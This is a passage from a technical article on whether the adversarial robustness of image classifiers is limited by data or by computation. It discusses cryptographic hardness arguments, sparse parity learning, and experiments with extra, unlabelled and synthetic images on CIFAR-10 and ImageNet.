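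The gap between training and test accuracy can't distinguish a data limit from a computation limit, because a network can memorise its training set robustly under either. In the hypercube task of Prach and Lampert, a network could store the label of every corner in its training data and round attacked inputs to the nearest corner. With 50,000 examples and 23 coordinates, its robust accuracy would be 100 per cent on the training set and about 50.6 per cent on new inputs. The gap can also close without any improvement on new inputs, because both figures fall towards 50 per cent if the network is too small to store its examples.

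Prach and Lampert found that image networks built to be robust can fit their training images robustly and can also learn to classify unaltered test images well. The architecture is therefore flexible enough for each task separately, but this does not rule out any of the three explanations in the table.

### Replacing the random labels with a secret key

The other tests face a more general obstacle. In the hypercube task, the designer labels each corner by tossing a coin, and a tiny last coordinate reveals the label. Suppose the designer instead draws a secret 128-bit key and labels the corners with a pseudorandom function, but changes nothing else.

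The original task is data-limited, because the examples give no information about the labels of corners they don't include. In the new task, about 140 examples are enough to determine the key. A learner with unlimited computation would find the key and classify every attacked input correctly, but an efficient learner can't find it, so the new task is computation-limited.

No efficient experiment on samples can detect the change. This follows from the definition of a pseudorandom function. Suppose an experiment takes labelled examples, runs any tests it likes on them, and ends with the verdict "data" or "computation". Someone could use it to attack the pseudorandom function:

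1. Take an unknown function g, which is either truly random or the pseudorandom function with a secret key.
2. Pick random corners x, obtain g(x) for each, and write down the input (x, δ·g(x)) with the label g(x). If g is random, these are examples from the original task. If g is pseudorandom, they are examples from the new one.
3. Run the experiment on these examples and adopt its verdict.

If the experiment is efficient, so is this procedure. By definition, no efficient procedure can behave noticeably differently on a pseudorandom function and a random one. The experiment must therefore return "computation" almost equally often in both tasks. If it is right 99 per cent of the time on the new task, it is wrong about 99 per cent of the time on the original.

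The argument applies to every test in the table, alone or in combination, because an experimenter can run them all on samples. It also applies to how accuracy changes with more data. With 23 coordinates, about 6.8 million examples let an efficient learner memorise enough corners to reach 90 per cent robust accuracy in both tasks, so accuracy on the computation-limited task improves with data exactly as it does on the data-limited one. With 3,072 coordinates, no feasible amount of data improves accuracy on either task. The table's prediction that more images will not help under a cryptographic limit therefore assumes that the inputs are too varied to memorise.

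If an efficient method learns a robust classifier from a given set of images, then neither data nor computation was the limit for that set at that level of accuracy. Failures are much harder to interpret. The argument doesn't make it likely that photographs contain a hidden cryptographic key, but ruling one out requires some knowledge of where the labels come from. Degwekar and colleagues give reasons of this kind for doubting that image classification contains cryptography.

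The number of weights a network needs is no better a test. *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar substitution to study model size. In its basic task, a hidden string P determines the labels, and to predict them a model must store about as many bits as P contains. The paper then replaces P with the output of a pseudorandom generator. If the generator stretches a 128-bit seed into a million bits, a learner with unlimited computation can find the seed and store only that. An efficient learner can't tell the string from a random one, so it still has to store about a million bits. Garg and colleagues extend the construction with a second hidden string that only a robust model has to store. They leave open whether anything similar happens in real problems.

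### When extra data saves computation

Robust accuracy could rise with more images even if the limit is computation, because in some problems extra data reduces the computation needed for learning. Under a hardness assumption, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013) proved this for a fairly natural task in *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*.

Each input in their task is a list of n numbers, of which at most three are 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. Such lists arise when there are many possible features but few are active at once, as with the words in a search query. The learner has to come within ε of the accuracy of the best halfspace, even if no halfspace fits the labels perfectly. The number of examples it needs depends on its computing power:

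- With unlimited computation, about n/ε² examples are enough.
- With about n²/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors, an efficient algorithm succeeds.
- With only about n/ε² examples, no efficient algorithm succeeds if a conjecture by Uriel Feige about random 3-SAT problems holds.

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, the two amounts are 100,000 and 100 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A learner with 100,000 examples would be limited by computation, but more data would solve its problem.

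Even more data can replace computation. For n = 1,000 there are about 1.3 billion possible inputs. A learner with several examples of each input can record each one's most common label instead of searching for a halfspace.

Feige conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm can certify, for most random 3-SAT problems with a large, fixed number of conditions per variable, that no choice of values comes close to satisfying all the conditions. Daniely and colleagues turn each condition into two labelled examples, so that a good halfspace corresponds to a good choice of values. An efficient learner that needed few examples could then distinguish nearly satisfiable problems from random ones. In 2013, the best known algorithm for certifying even that the conditions can't all hold at once needed on the order of √n conditions per variable, where n is the number of variables.

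The theorem concerns ordinary learning, but adding a tiny coordinate to each input that reveals its label would turn the task into a robust-learning task with the same trade-off, because rounding undoes small changes to the other coordinates. A gain from extra images therefore does not rule out a computation limit that is milder than the cryptographic ones.

### The plateau in learning sparse parities

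Researchers have studied a milder limit of this kind in trained networks, using a task called sparse parity. The task is like working out which k of n switches are connected to a light bulb, when flipping any one of those k changes whether the bulb is on. The learner sees random settings of all n switches, each with the resulting state of the bulb.

With three relevant switches among 50, there are 19,600 candidate rules. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones, so on average about 0.6 wrong candidates are left after 15 examples and 0.02 after 20. A program that tests every candidate would finish in a fraction of a second.

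Gradient descent needs far more data because partly correct guesses score no better than wrong ones. A rule that uses two of the right switches and one wrong one agrees with the bulb exactly half the time, as does a rule with three wrong switches. Statistical query algorithms therefore need on the order of n^k queries of moderate precision, although about k·log n examples are enough to identify the rule. Gaussian elimination finds the rule from about n examples in about n³ steps, but it fails if some of the labels are wrong. Researchers believe that with wrong labels every algorithm needs n^(ck) steps for some constant c > 0.

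Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, trained fifteen kinds of network on parities with up to 30 bits, of which up to four were relevant. At the best learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in every configuration reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps. The networks also learned parities of 50 bits when nearly half of the training labels were wrong, so they were not carrying out Gaussian elimination.

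In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent for a long time and then rose abruptly. For an idealised network with k ≥ 3, Barak and colleagues proved that the share of training time with error above 49 per cent approaches 100 per cent as n grows.

Barak and colleagues found that the weights on the relevant bits grew steadily throughout the plateau, which suggests that the network was not guessing at random until it hit on the right rule. Random guessing would also sometimes succeed early, and none of a million runs did. The gradient is slightly different for relevant and irrelevant bits, and many steps amplify this difference. In their analysis, the difference for k relevant bits among n is of order n^(−(k−1)/2), or about 1/50 for three relevant bits among 50, ignoring constants. Detecting a difference that small takes about 2,500 examples, compared with the 20 that nearly identify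 the rule.

This complicates the test that adds computation but no data. Someone might train a network ten times longer, see no improvement, and stop just before the abrupt rise, so a flat curve is weak evidence that computation doesn't help.

Studying the shape of the loss would not distinguish the two limits either. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) considers learning the parity of all n bits with a tensor network, here a tree of small tables of numbers. The paper proves that no false minimum blocks learning, at least among solutions of minimal size. But from a half-learned state, moving a small distance d lowers the loss by only about d^(n/2) or less. With n = 50, a move of 0.1 would lower the loss by something like 10⁻²⁵.

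Barak and colleagues also trained networks with 100 hidden units on fixed sets of examples, going through each set many times. When the set was large, accuracy on new inputs kept up with accuracy on the training set. When it was very small, the network never learned the rule. For sizes in between, the network memorised the training set first, and its accuracy on new inputs caught up much later without any new data. This delay is known as grokking.

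The range of workable training set sizes depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights a little at each step. More weight decay let the network learn from fewer examples, but too much stopped it from learning at all. A failure caused by a poor choice of weight decay could therefore be mistaken for a shortage of data.

### Trading data, width and training time

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, proved a lower bound that combines these resources. Suppose a network has r weights and trains for T steps with slightly noisy gradients, each as precise as an average over m examples. Up to logarithmic factors, if

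r·T·m / δ ≤ ½ · (number of candidate rules),

then for some parity there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the training run is independent of the rule. A network can escape the bound with more weights, more steps, more data or more luck.

For three relevant bits among 50, the right-hand side is 9,800. A network with 100 hidden units has 5,000 weights in its first layer alone, so it passes this threshold within two steps. The bound describes how the required computation grows with n and k, but it rules out very little at this size.

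Wider networks need less data because they are more likely to contain a hidden unit that starts out connected to all the relevant inputs. Suppose each unit starts out connected to s of the n inputs, chosen at random. If these include all k relevant ones, training needs about s^(k−1) examples to identify them, instead of n^(k−1). With n = 50, k = 3 and s = 10, that is about 100 examples instead of 2,500, ignoring constants, but only about one unit in 163 is connected to all three relevant inputs.

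Edelman and colleagues tested this in about 200,000 training runs, in which networks learned the parity of three or four bits out of 50 to 300. They varied the width from 10 to 100,000 hidden units and the training set from 100 to a million examples. Wide networks often succeeded with training sets on which narrow ones failed, and greater width essentially never hurt. Networks needed many more training steps when the training set was close to the smallest that worked.

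The table compares the number of examples enough to nearly identify a rule with the number that networks have learned from. The first row comes from *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the second from *Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026), and the third from Edelman and colleagues. The last column lists dataset sizes that worked, which may not be the smallest possible.

| Relevant bits | Candidate rules | Examples that nearly identify the rule | Examples that networks learned from |
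|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | 1,140 | 11 to 16 | About 300 |
| 6 of 20 | 38,760 | 16 to 21 | 16,384 |
| 4 of 100 | 3,921,225 | 23 to 28 | 2,000, in 96 to 98 per cent of runs at some widths |

*RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) summarises a conjecture by Emmanuel Abbe and co-workers that, when k of n bits are relevant, the minimum number of examples standard networks need grows as n^(k/2). For three relevant bits among 50, that is about 350 examples, ignoring constant factors. Larger networks can often learn from fewer examples.

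Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, describe the trade-off between data and width more precisely. They measure what they call effective width, roughly the number of different features that the hidden units compute, because many near-identical units are no more useful than one. In their idealised model of training, a parity becomes detectable when the effective width times the number of examples reaches about n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors. Halving the data therefore doubles the effective width required. Representing the parity takes only about k hidden units, so the extra width serves only to find it. Their experiments support the predicted dependence on n.

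If image networks behave similarly, robust accuracy could rise with a larger training set, and also with a larger network trained on the same images. The first result would suggest a data limit and the second a computation limit, although both would come from the same trade-off.

Extra data can also make learning slower. In some of Edelman and colleagues' experiments, the success rate fell as the training set grew and recovered only at much larger sizes. They noticed that this depended on weight decay but didn't explain it. Liu and colleagues found a related effect when six of the 20 input bits were relevant. A network trained on 16,384 examples converged in 1,500 steps, while one trained on all 1,048,576 possible inputs needed more than 2,000. Each step used the whole training set, so training on the smaller set took about a hundredth of the computation.

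Liu and colleagues trace the speed-up to chance imbalances in small samples, which make the second layer grow faster, and this speeds up learning in the first layer. Starting with a small set of randomly labelled examples helped about as much as starting with correct labels, so the benefit did not come from information about the rule. Adjusting each layer's initial weights or learning rate removed most of the difference. This is a flaw in the training method, but in a test that adds data at fixed computation it would look like evidence that data doesn't help.

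Ma (2026), in *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States*, separated the effect of new information from that of extra training. Ma trained networks on 64 examples of 11-bit strings, labelled with the parity of the first bit, the first two bits and so on, and then copied each trained network. One copy received new strings and another received the same number of duplicates of old ones, and both trained for 800 more steps with the same settings. Large additions of new strings, up to 1,216, moved the learned function towards the true parity. Small additions made it more fragmented, so a small increase in data could look useless even when a large one would help.

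Ma also followed 30 networks trained on fixed sets of 1,280 examples. Within 220 passes through the data, 24 moved away from the rule after learning it, and at least 20 of those later returned. The data determined the same rule throughout, so accuracy measured only once can depend heavily on when training stops. Comparing training on new examples with training on duplicates removes the effect of extra training steps, but it can't separate a data limit from a computation limit, because new examples can make a rule easier to find even when the old ones already determined it.

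## Image experiments that change the training data

If image networks are short of data, they should become more robust when they train on more images for the same number of steps. Prach and Lampert tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained networks on subsets of each collection. When they divided the number of images by k, they multiplied the number of passes through them by k to keep the amount of computation the same.

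Their networks come with certificates, so the results don't depend on how good an attack is. The networks have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and the ℓ2 limit was 36/255, or about 0.14, so for a prediction to be certified, the score of the correct class had to lead every other score by about 0.2. Some networks were convolutional, applying the same small filters all over the image. Others were fully connected, with no built-in information about which pixels are next to each other.

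On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points each time the number of images doubled, and reached about 62 per cent with all 50,000. On CIFAR-100, the gains were small at first, because networks trained on very few images did little better than guessing. On MNIST, the gains shrank as certified accuracy approached its maximum. Schmidt and colleagues had suggested that building knowledge about images into a network could reduce the need for data. Convolution is one way to do this, but convolutional and fully connected networks did about equally well if they trained for long enough.

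Prach and Lampert also kept the images fixed and trained three models for longer. Accuracy rose, but by less with each doubling of the training time. They conclude that robust performance depends mainly on the number of images, although they expect longer training to help more when there are more images. If cryptographic hardness applied to the whole task, no practical number of extra images would have helped.

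If each doubling of the training set added 5 points, it would take roughly 4 million images to raise certified accuracy from 62 to 94 per cent, the ordinary accuracy of a standard network. It would probably take more, because the gains are likely to shrink at high accuracy, as they did on MNIST.

Low certified accuracy could also mean that the networks are too small or too constrained to be robust. To check this, Prach and Lampert trained networks for 3,000 passes with a loss that rewards a large lead for the correct class, and without the usual random cropping and flipping. A fully connected network was certifiably correct on almost every CIFAR-10 training image, even for changes of length 1, seven times the usual limit. It did much worse on test images at every limit.

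The constraints don't rule out good ordinary accuracy either. With only the loss changed, the same architecture reached either 93.2 per cent ordinary accuracy with no certified accuracy, or 76.8 per cent ordinary and 61.7 per cent certified accuracy. Capacity is therefore not the limiting factor with 50,000 images, although much larger datasets might need larger networks.

### Why each doubling helps about equally

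Prach and Lampert don't know why certified accuracy rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of training images, but they suggest two possible reasons. One is that a network's answer on a test image may depend only on the k training images closest to it. The nth training image added has about a k/n chance of being among them. Going from n₁ to n₂ images therefore changes the closest k about k·ln(n₂/n₁) times, so each doubling produces about the same number of changes.

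The other possible reason is how the distance from a test image to the nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows. If images effectively vary in d* dimensions, this distance is proportional to n^(−1/d*), where n is the number of training images. For large d*, the distance is nearly linear in log n. From the distances between CIFAR-10 images, Prach and Lampert estimate that d* is about 28. Halving the distance would then take 2²⁸ (about 270 million) times as many images.

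They calculate that at least 10³¹ images would be needed to bring the nearest one within a distance of about 1. Copying the label of the nearest training image would then be very robust, but nobody could collect that many images. The networks improve much faster than this, presumably because they learn patterns that images far apart have in common.

### Unlabelled photographs

In 2019, two groups added images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images instead of taking subsets. CIFAR-10 is a labelled part of 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection that mostly shows things outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise those ten classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They used its scores to pick 50,000 new images for each of the ten classes, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image. They then used an ordinary network to predict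 labels for these 500,000 images, and trained a final network on the new and original images with TRADES, the variant of adversarial training.

Robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 rose from 55.4 to 62.5 per cent, and ordinary accuracy rose from 84.9 to 89.7 per cent. Carmon and colleagues attribute the robust gain to the unlabelled images. The gain is about 2 points per doubling of the data, less than in Prach and Lampert's experiment, but the two experiments used different networks, limits and measures of robustness. The first 100,000 extra images gave about half of the gain. Better training settings might have increased it, but they were hard to tune for each amount of data.

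The labels on the extra images mattered very little. SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, has about 73,000 main training images and 531,000 easier extra ones, all labelled. With the main images alone, robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 4/255 was 75.3 per cent. It rose to 86.0 per cent when Carmon and colleagues added the extra images with guessed labels, and to 86.4 per cent with the true ones. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* similarly reports that unlabelled images provided over 95 per cent of the gain from the same number of labelled ones. These results match those of Schmidt and colleagues for Gaussian data, where a robust learner needs many more inputs but hardly any more labels.

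New images also helped more than altered copies of old ones. Carmon and colleagues tried two standard ways of altering the training images, one of which hides a random patch of each image. Both improved ordinary accuracy when labelled data was scarce but had essentially no effect on robust accuracy. Adding new images helped noticeably, even when half of them were irrelevant. This is consistent with robustness being limited by the amount of data, since an altered copy adds little new information.

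But extra data does not make a network robust if the training method ignores attacks, and it mainly affects how well a robust method works. When Carmon and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on the same 550,000 images, its ordinary accuracy was 96.4 per cent and its robust accuracy was zero.

### Training on a billion images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues scaled adversarial training from millions of images to more than a billion. Their largest network had about a billion weights and trained on ImageNet and DataComp-1B, a set of about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. The DataComp images have no class labels, so the network learned to match each image to its caption. To save computation, the researchers trained it first on small versions of the images with weak attacks, then briefly on larger versions with stronger ones.

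The network correctly classified 71.0 per cent of ImageNet test images attacked with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The ℓ∞ limit was 4/255, half the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The best earlier network had reached 59.6 per cent with about a twelfth of the computation. The 11-point gain can't be attributed to data alone, because the network size and the computation also increased.

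Smaller comparisons by Wang and colleagues separate these factors better. The table gives robust accuracy under a somewhat simpler attack at the same limit. "Large" and "huge" are two standard sizes of vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches.

| Network | Different training images | Images processed, with repeats | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.28 million | 294 million | 54.7% |
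| Large | About 13 million | 294 million | 56.1% |
| Large | About 13 million | 827 million | 58.3% |
| Huge | 1.28 million | 294 million | 54.9% |
| Huge | About 13 million | 827 million | 60.5% |
| Huge | About 1.3 billion | 5.2 billion | 68.2% |

The first two rows differ only in the training images. Ten times as many images raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points, or less than half a point per doubling. The effect is much smaller than on CIFAR-10, but the conditions were also less favourable for extra data, because most of the added images belong to classes that the ImageNet test doesn't include, and the network saw each image about 20 times instead of 200.

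More computation helped mainly when there was more data. With 1.28 million images, the huge network was only 0.2 points better than the large one, and Wang and colleagues found diminishing gains from longer training. With 13 million images, longer training added 2.2 points and the larger network another 2.2. This suggests that the smaller dataset limited the larger network, at least with this training method.

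A broader comparison, using a different measure, finds a weaker effect of data. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They changed the colours of the test images, laid geometric patterns over them, or used blurred, noisy and artistic versions, among other alterations. They measured how often a model misclassified an image it had classified correctly before the change. This failure rate was 3.2 percentage points lower for every tenfold increase in training data.

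But larger models usually train on larger datasets. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two factors statistically, a tenfold increase in data lowered the failure rate by 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in model size lowered it by 12.5. Over the whole range of dataset sizes, the earlier estimate implies a difference of about 13 points and the adjusted one about 2.

Even the second estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data, because the models also differ in architecture, training objective and data quality. A version of DINOv2 trained on 142 million carefully selected images had the lowest failure rate, 10.3 per cent. Models trained on about 155 times as many images came close but did no better. A fairer comparison is between models with the same architecture in CLIP, a family trained on captioned images. Those with more training data were almost always more robust.

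The alterations were also not worst-case changes, since nobody used the models' gradients to search for the most damaging ones. There was no limit on their size, and some were plainly visible. A network can cope with blurred photographs and still fail on changes designed to fool it, so the study provides little evidence about the cause of adversarial examples.

Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, reviewed 77 papers on how training data affects adversarial robustness. They conclude that a classifier needs more examples to be both accurate and robust than to be just accurate. They add that most papers examine one property of the data at a time, even though these properties are hard to change independently.

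### Directions in which images hardly vary

The experiments described so far changed the number of images. Others changed what the images contain, to test whether photographs have something like the label-revealing coordinate of the constructed tasks. Prach and Lampert looked for one among the principal components of CIFAR-10, which are perpendicular directions in the space of images, ordered from most to least variation. There are as many components as numbers in an image, and the first few account for most of the variation.

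Prach and Lampert kept some of the components, removed the rest from both training and test images, and turned the result back into images. They then trained an ordinary network and a certified one on each version.

| Components kept | Share of the variance | Ordinary accuracy of the ordinary network | Certified accuracy of the certified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 | 100% | 94% | 62% |
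| 1 to 512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1 to 16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513 to 3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1 to 16 and 513 to 3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

Components 513 to 3,072 contain only 2 per cent of the variance, yet an ordinary network reached 85 per cent accuracy with them. The certified network did no better than guessing, even on its training images. The last 1,024 components contain 0.02 per cent of the variance and still gave 39 per cent ordinary accuracy.

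The version in the last row resembles Prach and Lampert's hypercube task. The first 16 components vary a lot, but an ordinary network using only these classified 99 per cent of training images correctly and only 43 per cent of test images. Adding the low-variance components doubled test accuracy to 86 per cent but raised certified accuracy by only 4 points. Prach and Lampert take this as a sign that CIFAR-10 shares some of the features that make the hypercube task hard.

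The first of two important differences is that an attacker can set a label-revealing coordinate to zero but can't simply erase the low-variance components. On a scale from 0 to 1, CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so 2 per cent of the variance corresponds to a typical length of about 2, which is 14 times the attacker's limit. The attacker instead has to find small changes that disrupt the particular patterns a network relies on.

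The other difference is that CIFAR-10 networks don't need these components. Without the last coordinate, ordinary accuracy in the hypercube task would fall almost to chance. On CIFAR-10, removing components 513 to 3,072 reduced ordinary accuracy only from 94 to 91 per cent. Certified accuracy hardly changed, so the gap between the two shrank only from 32 to 30 points. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as patterns in the middle components or patterns that no fixed set of directions can isolate.

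### Removing fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, used a broader definition of the patterns that an attacker can exploit. For them, a feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

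E[ y·f(x) ] > 0

It is fragile if an attacker can reverse this relationship with changes δ within the limit:

E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y·f(x + δ) ] < 0

A coordinate that reveals the label can be an extreme case of a fragile feature, and Ilyas and colleagues point out that Bubeck and colleagues' construction implicitly relies on such a feature.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether photographs have useful fragile features by perturbing every CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a different, chosen class. The perturbations had an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so the images looked almost the same as before. The paper then labelled each image with the chosen class. For example, a picture of a dog, perturbed so that the network classified it as a cat, would be labelled "cat".

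A new network trained on these seemingly mislabelled images classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly when the classes were chosen at random. In a second version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network that learned from what people could see in the images would give wrong answers. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the chosen class, since accidental patterns found only in the original training set would not have helped the new network classify test images.

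Ilyas and colleagues then tried to remove the fragile features:

1. They trained a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5.
2. For each training image, they took another training image at random and changed it in 1,000 small steps, until the last hidden layer of the adversarially trained network responded to it in nearly the same way as to the first image.
3. They gave the changed image the label of the first image.

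The random starting image has no connection with the label, so only the patterns that the adversarially trained network uses should predict the label in the new dataset. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on the new images, without any attacks, and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they built another dataset the same way from an ordinary network.

| Training method and images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
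|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, fragile features removed | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Ordinary training produced a much more robust network once most of the fragile features were gone. When the changed images started from random noise instead of other photographs, robust accuracy at the larger limit was even higher, at 29.4 per cent. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that vulnerability comes partly from the dataset, not only from the training method. But the robust patterns came from the original photographs, and ordinary training on those photographs had made little use of them, so the result also supports the hypothesis that ordinary training favours fragile solutions.

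The experiment is weaker evidence that robust patterns are easy to find, because the new images were made using a network that adversarial training had already made robust, and they contain some of what that network learned. It shows that ordinary training can pick up robust patterns after another method has found them. The adversarially trained network itself, with 70.9 per cent robust accuracy, is the best evidence that an efficient method can find them in the first place.

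The networks trained on modified images were also much less robust than adversarially trained ones, and the gap grew with the limit. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks. Their network trained on modified images had 42.2 per cent robust accuracy at a limit of 3/255 but only 2.0 per cent at 8/255, while an adversarially trained network had 83.2 and 61.6 per cent. These figures may be somewhat too high, because each attack targeted one particular wrong class.

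To find out why, Crawford and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way from different random starting weights. If a perturbation designed for one network also changes the outputs of the other four, it probably manipulates a pattern in the data rather than exploiting a quirk of that one network. At 8/255, over 90 per cent of the successful attacks on the network trained on modified images changed the others' outputs by at least a tenth of the usual difference in output between images of the two classes. The network had apparently learned fragile features again. Crawford and colleagues argue that robust features are built from many fragile ones, so training on a different dataset cannot make a network rely only on the robust combinations.

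Fragile features don't account for every adversarial example, though. Some come from quirks of individual networks, mostly when the changes to the image are very small. For an ordinary network and changes limited to 3/255, about 40 per cent of successful attacks changed the other networks' outputs by less than a tenth of the usual difference. At 8/255, only 0.2 per cent did.

The effect of the modified images also depends on how a network learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied self-supervised training, in which a network learns from images without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts. Fragile features were much less useful for these networks than for networks trained with labels. But the self-supervised networks were still largely vulnerable to AutoAttack when trained normally on the robust features. Removing fragile features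 from the data is therefore not a reliable substitute for training that takes attacks into account.

### Computation limits that remain possible

In the cryptographic tasks, no efficient learner can do better than guessing once the clue is removed. A procedure like that of Ilyas and colleagues would not change this. In Degwekar and colleagues' main task, someone with the key could replace each training input with a random input of the same class and make the label bit meaningless, but the learner would still have to predict a pseudorandom function.

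On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a certified network reached 61 per cent without the low-variance components. After Ilyas and colleagues removed most of the fragile features from the training data, ordinary training reached 48 per cent robust accuracy at the smaller limit. Efficient algorithms can therefore find many robust patterns in CIFAR-10, so at least part of the task isn't cryptographically hard.

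Cryptographic hardness could still explain part of the adversarial vulnerability if there are some images for which networks under attack can only guess. A guess among ten classes is wrong 90 per cent of the time, so the share of such images can be at most the robust error divided by 0.9. In Carmon and colleagues' comparison, that maximum is about 50 per cent for networks trained on the original 50,000 images and 42 per cent for those trained on 550,000. None of these experiments gives a reason to think that such images exist, but they can't rule them out while robust accuracy is so far below ordinary accuracy.

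A milder computation limit would be even harder to detect. Suppose a tiny coordinate reveals the label in a sparse parity task. Ordinary training would rely on this coordinate, but a network trained without it could still learn the parity from enough examples, so its accuracy would rise above chance.

When many bits are relevant and some labels are wrong, computation would be the obstacle for a learner with few examples. But adding examples would still raise the network's accuracy, as it does on CIFAR-10.

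## Image experiments that add computation but no new real images

Gains from new photographs could reflect either a data limit or a mild computation limit, because extra data can also reduce the computation needed. Other experiments keep the photographs fixed and use more computation. The simplest way is to train for longer, but each doubling of training time helped Prach and Lampert's certified networks less than the one before. A more successful way is to train an image generator on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, use it to produce millions of synthetic images, and train a classifier on those.

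### Why synthetic images add no information

Let W be whatever a learner needs to know about the classes, X the training images and Y the synthetic images. If the generator learned only from X, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. This is the data-processing inequality, and it holds however many synthetic images the generator produces.

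In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian task, for example, a learner with one training input could treat it as the centre of its class and draw a million new inputs around it. Averaging them would return the original input, so robust accuracy would stay at about 1 per cent.

Training the generator, sampling from it and training the classifier together form one algorithm whose only input is the photographs. If this algorithm reaches 70 per cent robust accuracy, the photographs were sufficient for that accuracy, so a shortage of data does not explain a lower figure from direct training. The algorithm also finishes in a practical time, so cryptographic hardness cannot have prevented it from reaching 70 per cent.

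### From 57 to 71 per cent without new photographs

*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) proposed that generated images could fill in the space between real ones. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues then developed the idea in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). They trained a generator and an ordinary classifier on the CIFAR-10 training images, and used the classifier to label the generator's output. They then trained a third network adversarially on a mixture of real and generated images.

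The best earlier network without extra data had 57.1 per cent robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. A network of the same size reached 63.6 per cent with a million synthetic images, and 66.1 per cent with 100 million and five times as much training. The best network trained with extra photographs had 65.9 per cent. Synthetic images therefore improved robustness as much as the extra photographs did, though the training lengths were not matched.

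Gowal and colleagues also compared generators on a smaller network, which had 54.4 per cent robust accuracy without synthetic images. The crudest generator, a Gaussian distribution fitted to the training images of each class, produces little more than coloured blurs. It raised robust accuracy by 0.9 points, a little over twice the standard deviation between training runs. The best generator, a diffusion model, raised it by 6.3 points. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then turn pure noise into a new image in many small steps. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) also found that diffusion models helped much more than generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generator.

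To see what the generators contributed, Gowal and colleagues looked for the closest match to each synthetic image. For the diffusion model, 29 per cent of the matches were training images, 29 per cent were test images and the rest were other synthetic images, so the model was not just copying its training set. When they instead blended pairs of training images, which is a standard way of altering data, 90 per cent of the matches were training images. This may explain why altered copies have done so little for robustness.

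*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the diffusion model with a newer one, EDM, and changed little else. Robust accuracy rose from 66.1 to 70.7 per cent, although people can't see the difference between the two models' images. The two networks were the same size and trained for the same number of passes, but the new one used 50 million synthetic images instead of 100 million.

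In a separate experiment, they changed only the number of different synthetic images. Every network in the table trained for the same number of steps.

| Different synthetic images | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 50,000 | 55.7% | 48.9% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
| 5 million | 64.1% | 64.1% |
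| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

The first row shows robust overfitting. Without synthetic images, the network kept improving on attacked training images while it got worse on new ones. Doubling its training time lowered the best robust accuracy from 54.6 to 53.1 per cent. With 20 million synthetic images, training six times as long raised it from 63.7 to 67.3 per cent.

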